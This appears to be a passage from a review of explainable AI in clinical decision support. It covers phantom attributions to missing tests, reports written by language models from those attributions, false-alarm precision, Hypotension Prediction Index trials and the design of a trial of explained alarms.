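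If a patient hasn't had an amyloid scan (which detects a protein linked to Alzheimer's), the software has to put something in its place, such as the average result. The attribution method then gives credit to that invented value. The study calls this phantom attribution and measures it as a share of the total, ignoring whether each input raised or lowered the risk:

$$\text{phantom share}=\frac{\sum_{k\,\in\,\text{missing}}|\phi_k|}{\sum_{k}|\phi_k|}$$

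Here $\phi_k$ is the attribution for test $k$. The study used 307 people with complete records and hid up to four types of test from the software. Depending on how the software filled in the missing results, 12% to 23% of the attribution went to hidden tests. With four types hidden, the share was 28% to 45%.

Four language models then wrote 51,200 reports from these attributions. With no special instructions, the open-weight models described only 48% of the missing tests as missing. Naming the missing tests in the prompt raised this to 88%, and reports cited them as evidence one-twentieth as often.

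A report may also state whether doing a missing test would change the prediction, which could help a doctor decide whether to order a spinal tap. The researchers could check these statements by restoring the hidden result and running the prediction model again. Even when the prompt named the missing tests, only 27% to 41% of the statements were correct, which is worse than random guessing. When a program checked each statement against the prediction model and sent mistakes back for correction, accuracy rose to 69% for the open-weight models and 99.9% for a proprietary one.

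With or without the checking program, the open-weight models described the direction and importance correctly in 86% to 88% of their claims about tests that patients did have. A doctor would probably notice if a report cited a scan the patient never had, but couldn't tell that a report had reversed the effect of a real scan without access to the prediction model.

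## Whether explanations help with false alarms

In most of the experiments described so far, clinicians were working on a case when the system's advice appeared. An alarm, by contrast, can interrupt someone who is busy with another patient. Alarms are also often false, and staff who answer many false ones may begin to ignore the true ones, a problem known as alarm fatigue.

A better model or a higher threshold produces fewer false alarms. An explanation appears only after the alarm has gone off, so it can't prevent a false one. At most, it can help a clinician dismiss a false alarm sooner or act on a true one. The algorithm in *Improving sepsis prediction in intensive care with SepsisAI* had a low rate of false alarms on past records without any explanation. The paper discusses SHAP and similar methods only as a way to build clinicians' trust later.

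### What dismissing alarms would do to precision

The earlier example of a recovery room with 44 patients a day, six of whom become hypotensive, used the middle of three thresholds that Palla and colleagues reported. The last row of the table is hypothetical. It uses the same threshold and assumes that explanations lead staff to dismiss half of the false alarms and a tenth of the true ones.

| Threshold | Alarms acted on | True | False | Patients missed | Precision |
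|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 18.9 | 4.7 | 14.2 | 1.3 | 25% |
| Middle | 11.2 | 3.7 | 7.5 | 2.3 | 33% |
| High | 3.9 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 4.1 | 50% |
| Middle, with explanations | 7.1 | 3.3 | 3.8 | 2.7 | 47% |

The ratio of true to false alarms among those acted on would be

$$\frac{3.7}{7.5}\times\frac{1-0.1}{1-0.5}\approx 0.89$$

which is a precision of 47%. Staff would miss 0.37 more patients a day, or one about every three days.

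The hypothetical explanations avoid about ten false alarms for each extra patient missed, while moving from the middle threshold to the high one avoids about three. But this advantage depends entirely on staff dismissing false alarms more often than true ones. If they dismissed half of the true alarms and half of the false ones, precision would stay at 33% and they would miss almost two more patients a day.

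Even the better trade-off may not be worthwhile, depending on how clinicians respond to an alarm. If a nurse just measures blood pressure more often, ten unnecessary responses are probably acceptable for catching one more fall in pressure. That many may not be acceptable if the response is to give the patient a drug or an intensive-care bed.

Nobody knows the real dismissal rates, because Palla and colleagues tested how well anaesthesiologists ranked patients by risk, not which alarms they would have ignored. There is also reason to doubt that explanations could achieve so much. The model's risks were well calibrated, so when it puts a group of patients at 33%, about a third of them become hypotensive. The explanation lists facts the model has already used, so it can't by itself show which patients those will be. The clinician needs information the model lacked, such as that a low reading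 came from a kinked line. Some clinicians would notice that without the explanation, and those dismissals shouldn't count as its effect.

For rarer events, explanations would have to help staff dismiss even more false alarms. *Sepsis Prediction for the General Ward Setting* tested a model on 17,441 hospital stays, of which 557 (3.2%) involved sepsis. The model flagged 3,532 stays, and 388 of those involved sepsis, a precision of 11%. Its sensitivity (the share of events it catches) was 69.7% and its specificity 81.4%, similar to the recovery-room model's 61.6% and 83.8%. Its precision was lower mainly because sepsis was much less common. With the same hypothetical dismissal rates, precision would rise to about 18%, so about four out of five alarms that staff acted on would still be false.

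Some of those false alarms would still be useful. Within 48 hours of the first alert, 29.1% of the flagged patients had a sepsis-related test, treatment or outcome, so doctors were evidently worried about many patients who never met the definition of sepsis.

### Fifteen physicians and 222 alerts

Whether an alert is useful is partly a matter of opinion, so some researchers ask physicians. The most detailed example is *Outlier detection for patient monitoring and alerting* (Hauskrecht, Batal and colleagues, 2012). The journal accepted it in August 2012, although a preprint copy dates from 2026. The patients had heart surgery in Pittsburgh between 2002 and 2006.

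The system didn't predict events such as hypotension. It looked for unusual decisions, on the theory that some of them would be mistakes. For each laboratory test and drug, a model estimated the probability of what the staff had done, given the patient's condition. The system then calculated

$$\text{anomaly score}=1-P(\text{action}\mid\text{patient's condition})$$

It calculated this score for the patient's condition before the action and again a day later, and used the lower score, so an action had to look odd on both days to produce a strong alert.

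Fifteen physicians, 12 of them fellows in specialist training, worked in groups of three. Each group reviewed 44 or 45 alerts about 20 patients. Every physician read the case, judged whether the alert was useful, said whether they would act on it and gave reasons. The researchers counted an alert as useful if at least two of the three physicians thought so, and used the same rule to decide whether the group would act on it.

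| Type of alert | Number | Useful | Would act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory test not ordered | 101 | 66% | 65% |
| Drug continued unexpectedly | 66 | 49% | 46% |
| Drug not given | 55 | 40% | 33% |
| All | 222 | 55% | 51% |

The share of alerts that were useful rose from 25% among those with the lowest scores to 66% among those with the highest, so a hospital could have reduced false alarms just by raising the threshold.

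The physicians often disagreed. Kappa for usefulness ranged from 0.18 to 0.60 between pairs of physicians in the same group, so three other physicians could easily have reached a different majority verdict on a given alert.

Clinicians rejected one alert that recommended continuing heparin, which prevents clots, for a patient who was going back to surgery because of persistent bleeding. The bleeding appeared only in the written notes, which the system didn't read. They rejected another that recommended stopping warfarin, which also prevents clots, after a heart valve replacement. The patient's blood was clotting more slowly than normal, but still not slowly enough for someone with a mechanical valve. A doctor looking after either patient would probably have rejected the alert immediately, with or without a list of factors. Explanations seem more likely to help a clinician who doesn't know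 the patient, such as one covering a ward at night.

The 55% is probably higher than a hospital would see. Hauskrecht and colleagues chose more of the strong alerts, and the physicians reviewed them at a computer, without other patients to look after or a history of false alarms. The researchers say their results compare well with drug-safety systems whose alerts clinicians override 49% to 96% of the time. The comparison favours their system, because busy clinicians also override some useful alerts.

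*Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism*, a review of research on septic shock, reports on a sepsis warning system in actual use. Across 362 alerts, 30% of the nurses who evaluated them said an alert had changed what they did, compared with 9% of providers (physicians and others who direct treatment). These were different alerts from the Pittsburgh ones, but the low figures are a reason not to assume that clinicians who say "I would act on this" will do so.

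Newer reviews can still leave out false alarms. In *A Proactive Longitudinal Clinical Agent for ICU Monitoring* (2026), clinicians rated 46 alerts without knowing which of two times came from the AI and which was the actual start of treatment. They judged most alerts appropriate, especially those up to six hours before treatment. But the comparison included only patients who received treatment, so it shows little about alarms for patients who never needed it.

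### Hypotension warnings that didn't explain themselves

The Hypotension Prediction Index shows how much a warning can achieve without an explanation of the algorithm. *Effect of a Machine Learning-Derived Early Warning System for Intraoperative Hypotension* (2020) reports HYPE, a randomised trial in Amsterdam in which 68 patients had surgery with either the warning system or standard care, and 60 completed the trial. The median time with a mean arterial pressure below 65 mmHg was 8.0 minutes with the system and 32.7 minutes without it. The estimated difference was 16.7 minutes (95% interval 7.7 to 31.0), which was not calculated by subtracting one median from the other.

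Its main outcome also accounted for how far the pressure fell:

$$\text{time-weighted average}=\frac{\text{depth below 65 mmHg}\times\text{minutes below 65 mmHg}}{\text{length of operation in minutes}}$$

A patient who spent 10 minutes at 55 mmHg during a 250-minute operation would score 0.4 mmHg. The median score was 0.10 mmHg with the system and 0.44 mmHg without it.

HYPE was a small trial at one hospital, and the staff knew which patients had the system. They received both the warning and a protocol for diagnosing and treating the problem, so the trial can't show how much of the benefit came from the prediction. Such protocols provide some of what clinicians want from an explanation. In a later trial, for example, the protocol used the variation in the volume of blood pumped by each heartbeat, the resistance of the blood vessels and other measurements to identify the likely cause and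 choose between fluid and drugs. These measurements describe the patient's circulation rather than the algorithm's reasoning, and are probably a better guide to treatment.

Other trials also found less hypotension. In *The Use of the Hypotension Prediction Index Integrated in an Algorithm*, a trial of 99 patients, the median time-weighted average of hypotension was 0.16 mmHg with the index and 0.50 mmHg without it. But patients treated with the index spent more time with high blood pressure and received more phenylephrine, a drug that raises it. False alarms may have contributed, since treating a predicted fall in pressure that would not have happened can push the pressure too high.

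Less hypotension hasn't clearly led to fewer complications. *Year in Review 2025* describes a trial by Habicher and colleagues in 150 patients having lung surgery. The index reduced hypotension, but five patients managed with it had kidney injury, compared with three who received standard care. That difference could easily be due to chance.

*Hemodynamic Management Guided by the Hypotension Prediction Index in Abdominal Surgery* (Ripollés-Melchor, Tomé-Roca and colleagues, 2025) reports the large trial that used the protocol described above. Among 917 patients at 28 hospitals, 6.1% of those treated with the index had moderate or severe kidney injury, compared with 7.0% of those treated without it. The interval for the relative risk was 0.54 to 1.49, so the result is compatible with either a substantial benefit or a substantial harm. The researchers didn't record blood pressure during surgery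 or whether staff followed the protocol, so we can't tell whether preventing hypotension failed to protect the kidneys or whether staff didn't prevent much hypotension.

Critics doubt that the index predicts much. Enevoldsen and Vistisen (2022), in *Performance of the Hypotension Prediction Index May Be Overestimated*, argue that the way its developers selected data made current blood pressure look like a better predictor than it is. For example, if a dataset leaves out patients whose pressure drifts down to 70 mmHg and then recovers, every remaining reading of 70 will come before hypotension. Vistisen and Enevoldsen (2024), in *CON*, add that this bias may have caused the algorithm to learn almost entirely from current pressure.

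*Hypotension Prediction Index Is Equally Effective in Predicting Intraoperative Hypotension* (Mulder, Harmannij-Markusse and colleagues, 2024) compared the index with a plain blood-pressure alarm in 100 patients and found that they performed similarly. The index's standard alarm agreed 97% of the time with an alarm set at 73 mmHg. Its precision was 31.9%, compared with 32.9% for an alarm set at 72 mmHg. The AUROCs for hypotension within five minutes were 0.89 for the index and 0.88 for current pressure.

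This doesn't contradict the trials, because warning staff at 72 mmHg may well help them keep a patient above 65. But the trials compared the index with standard care, so they don't show that the algorithm was necessary. An alarm set at 72 mmHg also needs no explanation, because an anaesthesiologist knows why it went off and can dismiss it if someone has just knocked the pressure sensor.

### Studies of explained alarms

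*Explainable artificial intelligence model to predict acute critical illness* reasonably argues that alarms should be explained because clinicians choose a treatment only once they understand which measurements raised the warning score. Its display for one patient with a 76.2% risk of sepsis highlighted fast breathing, a fast pulse and low albumin, a blood protein. This could save a nurse from searching the record. The argument is based on how clinicians work, however, and showing that they respond faster or more accurately with the display would take an experiment.

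Such experiments are very rare. For sepsis, the systematic review *Artificial Intelligence Models for Mortality and Outcome Prediction* found explanations in 64 studies, but few showed how those explanations would change what clinicians do or improve outcomes. In *Interpretability of an FDA-authorized AI/ML sepsis diagnostic tool improved by SHAP values* (2026), 15 nurses and 15 providers each completed eight assessments of whether they understood the SHAP values and how useful they found them. Clinicians need to understand the display for it to help with a false alarm, but understanding it doesn't show that they would dismiss the right alarms.

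*Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023) comes closer in design because it compared a written recommendation for treating sepsis with the same recommendation plus a SHAP chart. But the patients were already known to have sepsis, so clinicians had no alarm to dismiss.

*The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts* asked seven doctors and seven nurses about alerts that warn up to eight hours before a hospital patient deteriorates. They saw explanations from two methods that listed different factors for the same patient, and most weren't troubled by the disagreement as long as the alert was right. Six said they trusted accurate predictions more than accurate explanations. One senior nurse would take an alert seriously "even if the explanation's not that great". This is safe when the alert is right, but it means a weak explanation won't prompt this nurse to dismiss a false alarm.

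The participants warned that too many false positives would destroy their trust and cause alarm fatigue. But both of the study's scenarios used correct predictions, so it couldn't show how they would respond to a false alarm that came with an explanation. The researchers concluded that explanations matter most when a tool is new and less once clinicians have seen how well it performs. If that's right, a short experiment could overstate explanations' long-term value.

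*Implementation of an AI-Based Clinical Decision Support System Predicting In-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* examined how staff responded to alerts on real wards in Korea. After hospitals introduced the system, patients who triggered an alert received stronger antibiotics or critical care sooner, but neither difference was statistically significant. The study compared periods with and without the system, so it doesn't isolate the effect of explanations. It also didn't measure whether staff acknowledged the alerts, so it can't distinguish alerts they ignored from those they considered and rejected.

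The evidence on arrhythmia is even more limited. In *Lightweight and interpretable edge intelligence AI with intrusion detection*, 12 cardiologists read reports that combined SHAP values with text from a language model. Eleven agreed that the reports increased trust, and nine said they would be comfortable using the system as a diagnostic aid. However, the cardiologists did not have to respond to alarms, and the reports covered a few representative heartbeats, not the loose electrodes and patient movement that commonly set off a heart monitor.

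There is no good evidence yet that explanations reduce the burden of false alarms. They could even increase it, because a nurse might find an explanation convincing and act on a false alarm they would otherwise have dismissed. This is of some concern because explanations in the diagnostic experiments often failed to help clinicians reject wrong advice.

### A trial of explained alarms

A trial to settle whether explanations help with false alarms would give two groups of clinicians alarms from the same model at the same threshold, and add explanations for only one group. It should randomise wards or clinicians instead of patients, because a nurse who learns from explanations that the model gives too much weight to a certain drug will remember this when the next alarm comes without an explanation.

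A third group should have masked alarms, which the system records but doesn't show to staff. Otherwise, a true alarm can look false, because if a nurse responds and prevents hypotension, the record shows an alarm with no event after it. The masked group would show how many flagged patients become hypotensive when nobody receives a warning.

Hospitals can run trials of this kind. According to Critical Care Reviews, the SCREEN trial compared visible with masked sepsis alerts on the wards of five hospitals. It used a stepped-wedge design, in which wards switch conditions at different, randomly assigned times. A trial of explanations would be more reliable if it kept the groups separate throughout, because alarm fatigue builds up over time and could hide a benefit that appeared later.

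The researchers would need to record how quickly staff respond to true alarms, and report separately how often staff dismiss true alarms and false ones. They should also count events that staff missed, unnecessary treatments, and complications. To detect fatigue, they could check whether response times and dismissals change over several months.

Measuring dismissals would take far fewer patients than measuring complications. If staff dismissed 5% of true alarms without explanations and 10% with them, a trial would need about 430 true alarms in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At 3.7 true alarms a day, one recovery room would produce enough for both groups in about eight months. The trial would actually need more alarms than this, because the same few nurses would answer many of them.
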